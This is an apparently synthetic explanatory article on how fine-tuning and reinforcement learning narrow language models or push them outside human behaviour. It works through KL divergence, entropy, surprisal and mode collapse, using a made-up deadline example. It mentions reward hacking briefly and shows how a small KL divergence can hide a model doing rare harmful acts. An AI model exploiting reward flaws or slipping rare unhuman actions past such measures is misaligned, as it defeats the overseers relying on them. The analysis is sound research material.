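# Narrowing versus leaving the human distribution after fine-tuning

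## From predicting people to pursuing reward

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad phases. During pretraining, they train a neural network to predict text, most of which people wrote. During fine-tuning, they train the same network further, on far less material, to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. Fine-tuning can narrow the model's behaviour to a few of the many things people would do in a given situation. It can also cause the model to leave the human distribution, meaning that it starts to do things people would almost never do.

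If a researcher asks a hundred people for a joke, they will tell dozens of different ones. A model that tells the same joke every time has narrowed, but it is still within the human distribution because any of those people might have told that joke. It would leave the distribution if it replied with nonsense because an automatic humour rating happens to score that nonsense highly.

### Predicting human text

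*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over tokens, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the n tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

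A base model, the product of pretraining, represents a spread of possible continuations rather than one speaker with settled views. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person tells a model to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. Unless the model writes an object down in a hidden note, it hasn't chosen one, and each answer only has to fit the earlier answers. If the person asks at the end what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. The same applies to characters, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". The training text includes novels, screenplays, interviews and newspaper articles, and a prompt rules out some of the possible speakers but leaves many others.

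A base model is awkward to use for the same reason. Given a quiz question, it may continue with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in the training data usually come in lists, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

Predicting human text is also a different task from writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considers a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but predicting a line from left to right requires factoring, which is far harder, so the prediction task can require abilities the writers lacked. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also warns against treating the training task as a description of how the model works internally. In what follows, calling a base model humanlike is a claim about which outputs it produces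 and how often, not about how it computes them.

### Three distributions

The human distribution, h, gives the probability that people in a given situation would produce each possible output or plan. The base model, p, predicts human text, so it approximates h but does not equal it. The fine-tuned policy, π, is the model after further training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

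Researchers can only estimate h, by putting people in the situation and counting what they do. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability that p or π gives to any text. This makes it convenient to use p in place of h, which is often reasonable, but the two diverge early in training.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's full published recipe for a family of open models, shows how much selection goes into p. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam, adult content, very short pages and everything not in English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They gave science and software a larger share than these topics have on the web, and repeated the documents with the highest quality scores up to seven times. The final pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. A second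 stage, "midtraining", added 100 billion tokens. About 57.5 billion of those came from sources the paper labels synthetic, meaning that programs or other language models generated or rewrote the text. The result still counts as a base model, but it predicts a filtered, reweighted and partly artificial selection of writing, which differs from what people at large would say.

### Four measures

Comparing h, p and π takes four quantities from probability theory. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat.

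| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of π | −Σ π(x) log π(x): how spread out π is | A fair coin has 0.69 nats; a coin that always lands heads has 0 |
| Surprisal of x under h | −log h(x): how unexpected one outcome is | A six from a fair die has 1.79 nats; a one-in-a-million event has 13.8 |
| Support of π | Every x with π(x) > 0 | The support of an ordinary die is 1 to 6; a seven lies outside it |
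| KL divergence, KL(π‖p) | Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)): how far π has moved from p | If π is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and p is a fair coin, 0.37 nats |

Entropy is calculated from a single distribution, so it doesn't measure how closely a model's replies resemble what people write. Surprisal needs a reference distribution, and the choice matters because a reply may be unexpected under p but common among people whom the training data left out.

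In practice, a language model gives almost every token some tiny positive probability, so nearly every text is in its support, the set of texts with nonzero probability. Support is therefore a poor way to distinguish what a model can do from what it can't. A more useful notion is practical reach, the set of outcomes a model produces at least once in a stated number of attempts.

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. For the coins in the table, KL(p‖π) is 0.51 nats and KL(π‖p) is 0.37 nats. KL(π‖p) is infinite if π can produce something to which p assigns zero probability.

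### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Developers usually apply three methods in sequence, though some skip one. The methods differ in what they reward and where their training samples come from.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining but changes the text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses high probability. To do this with GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that this training minimises the KL divergence KL(data ‖ model). The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any demonstrated response falls towards zero,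 which pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstrated response.

Whether imitating examples keeps a model close to people depends on who wrote the examples. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning version, and the worked reasoning came largely from other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A model trained on such examples learns to imitate those models' output distributions rather than people's.

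Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on responses it generates itself. At OpenAI, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, then learned to score outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a contractor would prefer one output to the other. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them without human ratings, and an algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on conflicting preferences. They still preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

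RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, which may include answers that hardly anyone would write. Some preference tuning doesn't use human raters. For one stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs by treating a large model's answer as the better one and a much smaller model's answer as the worse one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which is possible for tasks such as mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for post-training reasoning models. The best-known example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a base model only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning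 and answer in the required format.

The procedure draws 16 attempts at each question and scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also points out that the reward shows that an attempt failed but not which step was wrong. Training with this signal still raised R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

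### How tightly the starting model holds

Both kinds of reinforcement learning can include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as the average reward under π minus β·KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the model before this stage (in RLHF usually the supervised model, not p itself) and β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, at an obvious cost in diversity. With one, the best policy is

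π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

This formula can allow the best policy to move far from π₀. Suppose π₀ produces an output once in a million attempts, and that output earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The best policy produces it about 2% of the time when β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.05 for its RLHF models. Reward scales differ between systems, so these figures only illustrate how sharply the result depends on β. They also assume that training reaches the best policy. An actual run must first sample the output, and a set of 16 attempts would include a one-in-a-million output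 only about once in 60,000 sets.

Developers have since weakened or removed the penalty. DeepSeek set its coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty, calling this common practice, and found that training stayed stable.

### Outputs and plans

A plan is a sequence of steps that someone chooses to bring about a result. People write plans down, so a base model can continue the heading "How I paid off my debts in two years" with a sensible list. The model gives a step a high probability if people who write such articles tend to include it, even if the step is bad advice. Whether the steps would clear the debts affects the model's predictions only to the extent that it influenced what people wrote.

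Reward makes training depend directly on results. In R1-Zero's training, a chain of reasoning became more likely when it ended in the right answer, whatever steps it contained. DeepSeek wanted this freedom, arguing that human examples cap a model's performance and prevent it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". DeepSeek hoped the method would allow such reasoning, but a higher score on a mathematics competition does not show that the model reasoned in ways people never do.

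A model may write in a strange mixture of languages while following an ordinary plan, such as a proof that any mathematics teacher would recognise. It may also issue computer commands that programmers type every day, but in an order and for a purpose that no programmer would think of. Someone who checks those commands one at a time will find nothing odd. For plans, p is probably also a poorer guide to h than it is for sentences, because people leave most of their false starts and rejected options out of what they publish, and do many things they never write down.

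A base model can still behave badly. Its training text covers human behaviour "good and bad", as Shanahan and colleagues put it, and with a suitable prompt it will play the murderous computer of science fiction. But because it predicts people, it mostly does what people do, which is somewhat reassuring because people have long experience of one another. When developers then train the model to win approval or pass a check, does its behaviour become less varied, or less human?

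## Two separate questions: how concentrated, and how human

Behaviour can lose either variety or human-likeness without losing the other. Entropy measures concentration, which depends only on the policy π. Human-likeness also depends on the human distribution h, and its basic measure is the surprisal of the policy's behaviour under h.

### Five ways to meet a deadline

Suppose an employee must present a report on Friday and is running late. People in this situation choose among five plans, with the following made-up probabilities.

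| Plan | Probability under h | Surprisal under h (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A: work through the night | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B: ask for an extension | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| C: ask a colleague for help | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| D: set off the fire alarm to stop the meeting | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| E: present a shorter report | 0.09999 | 2.30 |

The entropy of h is about 1.17 nats. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses the exponential of entropy, which gives the effective number of options in a distribution. For h, this is 3.2, so people's choices are about as varied as an even split among three plans.

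The first of four policies, the unchanged policy, chooses exactly as people do. Policy N always asks a colleague for help. Policy M sets off the fire alarm a quarter of the time and otherwise chooses as people do, so its probabilities are 0.375 for A, 0.225 for B, 0.075 each for C and E, and 0.25 for D. The fourth, "always D", sets off the alarm every time.

Policy N is narrow but human, because one person in ten would do the same. Policy M is unhuman, because it often does what only one person in 100,000 would do, but it is more varied than people are: it effectively uses 4.2 plans, compared with their 3.2. Always D is both narrow and unhuman, like a model that answers every request for a joke with the same high-scoring nonsense. The unchanged policy is neither narrow nor unhuman. All four combinations are therefore possible, so we can't tell from a policy's entropy alone whether its behaviour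 is human.

### What KL divergence adds together

KL divergence combines the two properties in one number. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into a difference of logarithms shows how:

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/h(x))

= −Σ π(x) log h(x) + Σ π(x) log π(x)

= (average surprisal under h) − (entropy of π).

KL therefore rises if the policy's average surprisal increases while its entropy stays the same, or if its entropy falls while its average surprisal stays the same.

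Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used this identity to describe what makes generated text or images look natural. He assumed that an observer looks at one sample at a time and judges it by its surprisal. A model trained only to keep surprisal low would always produce the most likely output, so he subtracted the entropy to reward variety. In the example of the five plans, a policy that always chooses to work through the night has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats, while people average 1.17, so it looks more human than people do if surprisal is the only measure.

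| Policy | Average surprisal under h | Entropy | KL(π‖h) | How often it chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 time in 100,000 |
| N | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | never |
| M | 3.75 | 1.44 | 2.32 | 1 time in 4 |
| Always D | 11.51 | 0 | 11.51 | every time |

Policies N and M have almost the same KL for different reasons, so the KL values alone are not enough to tell which policy sets off fire alarms. Compared with the unchanged policy, N's entropy is 1.17 nats lower, and its surprisal is 1.13 nats higher because C is less popular than the plans people usually choose. M's surprisal is 2.59 nats higher, and its entropy is 0.27 nats higher, which slightly lowers its KL.

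Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret KL as the average evidence that a policy's own actions give an observer trying to distinguish it from the reference. Each time N asks a colleague for help, the odds that the observer is watching N rather than a person rise tenfold. The evidence from M's actions varies much more. Any ordinary plan multiplies the odds of M by 0.75, which is weak evidence that the observer is watching a person, while a fire alarm multiplies them by about 25,000. These factors are the ratios π(x)/h(x), so a limit on the ratio would constrain the two policies very differently.

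Reporting surprisal and entropy separately is better than reporting KL, but average surprisal can still hide a departure from the human distribution. A policy that works through the night 85% of the time and sets off the alarm 15% of the time has an average surprisal of 2.32 nats, nearly the same as N's. To detect departure, a researcher has to measure how much of π's probability falls on outcomes that are very rare under h. For these five plans, any cut-off between one in 100,000 and one in ten gives the same result, because none of the plans has a probability under h in that range. Real behaviour has no such gap, so the researcher must choose a cut-off and defend it.

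### How a small KL can hide departure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analysed a family of policies that includes Policy M. Each policy samples from a reference distribution, except that with probability α it produces one particular output, whose probability under the reference is q. When α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is approximately α·log(α/q). The divergence grows almost in proportion to how often the policy produces the output, but only logarithmically with how rare the output is under the reference.

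If M set off the alarm in one case in a thousand instead of one in four, its KL would fall to about 0.004 nats, but M would still set off the alarm a hundred times as often as people do. A system that made a million such decisions a day would set off about a thousand alarms, even though its KL would be less than a hundredth of the KL of a harmless policy that always worked through the night. How much probability counts as "substantial" therefore depends on how often people use the system and how much harm the act does.

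A policy can also have a large KL even if it rarely behaves differently from the original model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a reward model scored highly, and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama 2 would have a KL of 13.35 nats. That is higher than the KL of always D, even though always D never does anything ordinary.

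KL is also hard to compare across training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning raised KL far more for a comparable amount of optimisation. The paper advises against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised, because some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the reward, while small, targeted changes could alter its behaviour substantially and barely raise KL. KL is still useful for tracking a single training run, but a rise in it does not show whether the model has narrowed or left the human distribution.

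### Other distances disagree

Replacing KL with another distance does not solve the problem. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Policy N is 0.90 from the human distribution and policy M only 0.25, so total variation ranks the policy that asks for help as much less human than the one that sets off alarms. Raising the probability of D from one in 100,000 to one in four counts for no more than raising it from one in four to one in two. Cohen and colleagues, who study how to keep a reward-seeking system close to a trusted policy, prefer KL because it heavily penalizes a policy for doing something the trusted policy almost never does.

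Reversing the arguments of KL also changes the ranking. KL(h‖π) averages over what people do, and is infinite for N because people often choose plans that N never chooses. For M it is only 0.29 nats. Huszár points out that a simple model that minimises KL(h‖π), the direction that supervised fine-tuning uses, may have to produce things people never do in order to cover what they do. One that minimises KL(π‖h) tends to avoid what people don't do, and may leave out much of what they do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, in discussing training, that KL with the policy first penalises the model only where it places probability. KL(π‖h) therefore adds no separate penalty for each plan that N has dropped.

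Researchers evaluating image generators faced this problem before language models were widespread. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that no single score can distinguish "mode dropping", in which a model omits part of the real distribution, from "mode inventing", in which it produces things outside it, and proposed two scores instead. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) adapted the idea to text. Precision is the probability that the model's output falls within the support of the reference distribution, and recall is the probability that a reference text falls within the support of the model.

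Researchers tested precision and recall on news articles. The reference collection contained world news and sport. One simulated model produced only world news, so it was too narrow. Another produced equal numbers of articles on world news, sport, business and technology, so half its output was off-topic. The two models had almost identical scores on MAUVE, a widely used measure of the similarity between two collections of text, but their precision and recall scores differed.

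Taken literally, these definitions would fail on the five plans. The fire alarm has a tiny positive probability under h, so it lies within h's support, and even always D has a precision of 1. In practice, Le Bronnec and colleagues estimated each support from 4,000 texts, counting a text as inside if a numerical representation of its content was close to that of one of the 4,000. A sample of 4,000 people would have only about a 4% chance of including someone who chose D, so the estimate would usually place the fire alarm outside the human range.

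When Le Bronnec and colleagues asked language models from 2023 to continue web pages, the instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained ones. By this measure, fine-tuning made the models' output narrower and kept more of it within the range of the human text. But the method compares the wording and content of texts, so it could miss a strange plan described in ordinary prose.

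### One answer and a thousand answers

"Human-like" can describe a single output or a whole distribution of outputs. Each of policy N's choices is human-like, since a tenth of people would make it. But its distribution of choices is not, because it always asks a colleague for help. If a thousand people chose independently, the chance that they would all do so is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

A judge who sees one output at a time can't detect this. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes a hypothetical judge who knows which sentences people write but not which sentences a model tends to produce. This judge can do no better than chance against a model that reproduces the human distribution perfectly, or against one that always returns the same human sentence. The judge would accept everything N produces and would catch M about a quarter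 of the time.

The result changes if the judge also knows the policy. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an ideal detector that is given both distributions and one text, which is equally likely to come from either source. It picks the source more likely to have produced the text. Its error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For N the error rate is 5%, because the detector picks N whenever the text is a request for help and is wrong only when a person wrote the request. For M it is 37.5%, because most of M's choices look ordinary.

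Hashimoto and colleagues proved that such a detector needs only two numbers for each output: its probability under the human distribution and its probability under the model. The model supplies its own probability. To estimate the human probability, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5. For Reddit comments, the average ratings correlated strongly (0.92) with how often the sentences occurred. This suggests that researchers can estimate the human probability of short, common sentences by asking people, but it is little evidence that they can do the same for elaborate plans that hardly anyone has seen.

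They then used the two numbers to score quality and diversity separately, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from people. In one experiment, they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes a program favour the model's most likely words more strongly. The quality of news headlines rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but their diversity fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. The collection became easier to tell from human work even though the individual headlines were more convincing. The models were small by present standards, but the scores are calculated the same way for models of any size.

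More samples make any fixed difference easier to find. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, consider a social media account that may belong to a person or a program. One post may be impossible to classify, but if the posts are independent, the total variation distance between whole collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number of posts the best detector needs grows with the inverse square of the distance for a single post, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. Ten choices would expose both N and M, because N would have made the same choice ten times and M would have set off at least one alarm with a probability of 94%.

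Recent studies have found differences between people and language models that appear only when many answers are compared. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and language models completed analogies. Each group's most common answers made up 64% of responses for people and 85% for models. Raters preferred the models' answers overall, but this advantage largely disappeared when the comparison included only each group's most common answers. The models scored well partly because they left out the weaker, rarer answers that people give.

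Average answers can also hide the difference. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with participants in an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. The models reproduced the general effect of the experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets bought, no model matched the spread of human answers better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and repeated the overall human distribution.

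A thousand identical answers are less clearly unhuman if the comparison is with one person, who may ask a colleague for help every Friday for years. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction after finding that a model gave the maximum rating in every trial with the word "only", even at a temperature of 1.0. Repeated runs of a model show random variation around one fixed judgement, whereas answers from many people also reflect real differences among them. N resembles a person with a settled habit rather than a population. That may be harmless in a model that advises one office, but the missing variety matters more in a model that advises millions of people, because such a model takes the place of a population.

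### Which people?

All these calculations assume that h is known. Schnell argues that no single, context-independent distribution of human writing exists, because mathematicians, schoolchildren, novelists and people using their second language all write differently. Plans also vary with context. Asking for an extension may be routine at a university and almost unheard of in a newsroom, so a policy that asks for one half the time would be ordinary only at the university. A claim that a model has left the human distribution therefore has to specify the people and the situation.

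In a 2023 experiment described by Schnell, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI. The essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable to a language model, probably because people writing in a second language use fewer words and constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the error rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors were in effect treating predictable writing as machine writing, so they classified fewer essays as AI-written after an AI had edited them.

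Using the base model p in place of h is also risky. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be infinitely far from people even when it is very close to the base model and the base model closely fits people. In their example, the base model gives a small probability to an act that people never perform. A policy identical to the base model then has a KL of zero from the base model and an infinite KL from people.

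The five plans show a milder version. Suppose the base model copies people 99% of the time and sets off the alarm the other 1%. It still fits human behaviour closely, with KL(h‖p) at about 0.01 nats. When measured against this base model instead of people, N's KL barely changes, from 2.30 to 2.31 nats, but M's falls from 2.32 to 0.60, so an error of one percentage point hides most of M's departure from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues expect such errors to be most serious in unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor has too little evidence to rule out acts that people would never perform.

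## How fine-tuning narrows a model

Fine-tuning pushes real models toward narrow behaviour like that of Policy N, the invented policy that always asks a colleague for help. This is partly due to the mathematics of maximising a reward and partly due to the data. Raters tend to like familiar answers, and developers sometimes collect their examples from only one or two sources.

### Mode collapse, lost diversity and entropy collapse

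The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older way of generating images. One network learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The first network can do well by repeatedly producing a handful of convincing images. The modes of a probability distribution are its peaks, and such a network has kept only a few of them. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), where it means a drastic bias towards particular completions and patterns.

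*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports an extreme case of narrowing. The researchers trained models to write out their reasoning and then predict how people choose between risky options. The models converged on a single chain of reasoning. For every problem, they computed the expected value of both options and then predicted a 50–50 split. Neither other reward functions nor a bonus for varied predictions fixed this.

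Kirk and colleagues measured output diversity in two ways, using 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Diversity within a prompt is the variety among the 16 outputs for one prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Diversity across prompts is the variety among 500 outputs, one from each prompt. A model that writes a different poem for each subject, but always the same poem for a given subject, has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. A model that answers every request with a random choice from the same twenty stories varies within each prompt, but its answers to 500 different prompts are hardly more varied than its answers to one.

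*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a substantial fall in a model's entropy during reinforcement learning, to a very low level. Researchers usually calculate this entropy from the model's choice of each next token, so it can miss sameness at a larger scale, such as when a model varies its words and sentence structures but makes the same point every time.

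### Why maximising reward concentrates a model

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring output because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, giving any probability to another output lowers the average reward. Suppose one joke scores 0.90 and another 0.89. A model that alternates between them averages 0.895, so it can raise its average reward by dropping the second joke, even though hardly anyone could tell which joke is better.

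This collapse would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want and training tried every possible output, so it is separate from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may want only the single best output for a task such as translation. They argue that a model that keeps a full distribution is more useful even then, because its probabilities indicate how uncertain it is.

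*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the objective itself pushes a model towards collapse during training, although researchers often blame too little exploration or too weak a penalty. In a simple idealisation, each output's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The odds of a higher-reward output over a lower-reward one then grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7 after 100 units of training and by about 22,000 after 1,000. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the reward shrinks as the outcome becomes more common. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

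If several outputs tie for the highest reward, plain reward maximisation gives a model the same expected reward whether it produces a mix of them or only one. Chance can determine which of the tied outputs training reinforces.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to p(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where p is now the starting model. The odds between two outputs are therefore:

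π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the starting model tells two jokes equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other, a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward joke by e², or about 7.4. The model then picks that joke 88% of the time when it tells one of the two. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward shifts the odds much further.

| β | Factor by which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds | Better joke's share, if the two began equal |
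|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this formula that the loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose. More computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to a narrow target. They describe a β of 0.001 as common, and DeepSeek used that value for R1-Zero.

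When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the starting model for any β. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time, by a rare method 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a very small β, the best policy uses the common method 80% of the time and the rare one 20%. Both methods are four times as likely as before, and the ratio between them is still four to one.

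GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because a correct method that starts a thousand times rarer than another will still be a thousand times rarer after training. But the starting model in that case already heavily favored one method. The formula explains why training doesn't make the rare method more common relative to the other, but not why it would become rarer.

Experiments show that a model can stop giving an answer even when that answer earns the same reward as the alternative. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the trained models ended up giving only a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred, but a few apparently settled on 2. The formula for the target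 distribution cannot account for those few, because with equal rewards the target never reverses the starting model's preference. Training on random samples can also eliminate an answer that the target would have kept.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the best policy under the penalty gives every action a probability above zero if the starting model does. This is compatible with the result from GX-Chen and colleagues because the two papers use different definitions. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ is above zero, but nobody will ever see that output. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution varied only if all the high-reward outputs have high probability.

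### Is the penalty pointing the wrong way?

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the direction of the penalty. The standard penalty, KL(π‖p), has a reputation for "mode-seeking" because, as Huszár pointed out, a simple model that minimises it may leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a language model is flexible enough to represent every peak of a distribution, so the direction of the KL penalty matters much less than the shape of the target distribution. If developers reverse the penalty to KL(p‖π), the best policy becomes β·p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards still keep their relative odds from the starting model, and in the researchers' experiments the reversed penalty did not prevent collapse by itself.

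The reply depends on training being able to reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what happens when it can't. For right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal target at small β is the starting model with all its wrong answers removed, which keeps the full variety of right ones. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training has to settle for an imperfect policy. If, for example, a varied policy is right 98% of the time and lies 1 nat from the starting model, while a narrow one is right 99% of the time and lies 5 nats away, then at a β of 0.05 the penalised reward is 0.93 for the varied policy and 0.74 for the narrow one. At a β of 0.001, the narrow policy scores higher, with 0.985 against 0.979. Repeating one safe answer is an easy way to gain a last percentage point of accuracy, and when the penalty is weak, that gain outweighs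 almost any loss of variety.

### Rescaling the reward

If the target causes the narrowing, developers can change it. For two outputs to end up equally likely, the rarer one's reward must be higher by β times the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues based their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), on this condition. Among outputs whose reward passes a threshold, MARA picks the one most likely under the starting model as an anchor, then raises the others' rewards just enough to make them as likely as the anchor. If two correct answers have starting probabilities of 40% and 4% and β is 0.01, MARA raises the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.023.

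On the task with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still followed the required format. The results on harder tasks were more modest. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests, with a reward model as judge, and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to creative questions. The starting model averaged 4.01. Standard reinforcement learning averaged 3.96 or 3.88, depending on the algorithm, and MARA averaged 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 with every method, including MARA.

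In a drug discovery test, where a chemical model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them, the method found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but it did not consistently find more structurally distinct groups among them. The theory predicts equal probabilities at the end of training, and these runs probably stopped well before that.

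### Raters who prefer the familiar

The formula takes the reward as given, but in RLHF it comes from people's judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgements contain a "typicality bias", meaning that raters systematically favour familiar text, as psychologists would expect. They tested for the bias in preference datasets and report that it plays a central role in mode collapse.

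A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters give slightly higher marks to text that is more likely under the starting model, which adds a bonus of α·log p(y) to the reward. In the formula for the best policy, this bonus raises p(y) to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and an answer that was nine times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely, even when the two are equally good. A weak preference for familiar answers can therefore have a large effect if it is large compared with β.

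Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. They report that in creative writing this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly. If rewording the prompt can bring the alternatives back, fine-tuning cannot have erased them from the model.

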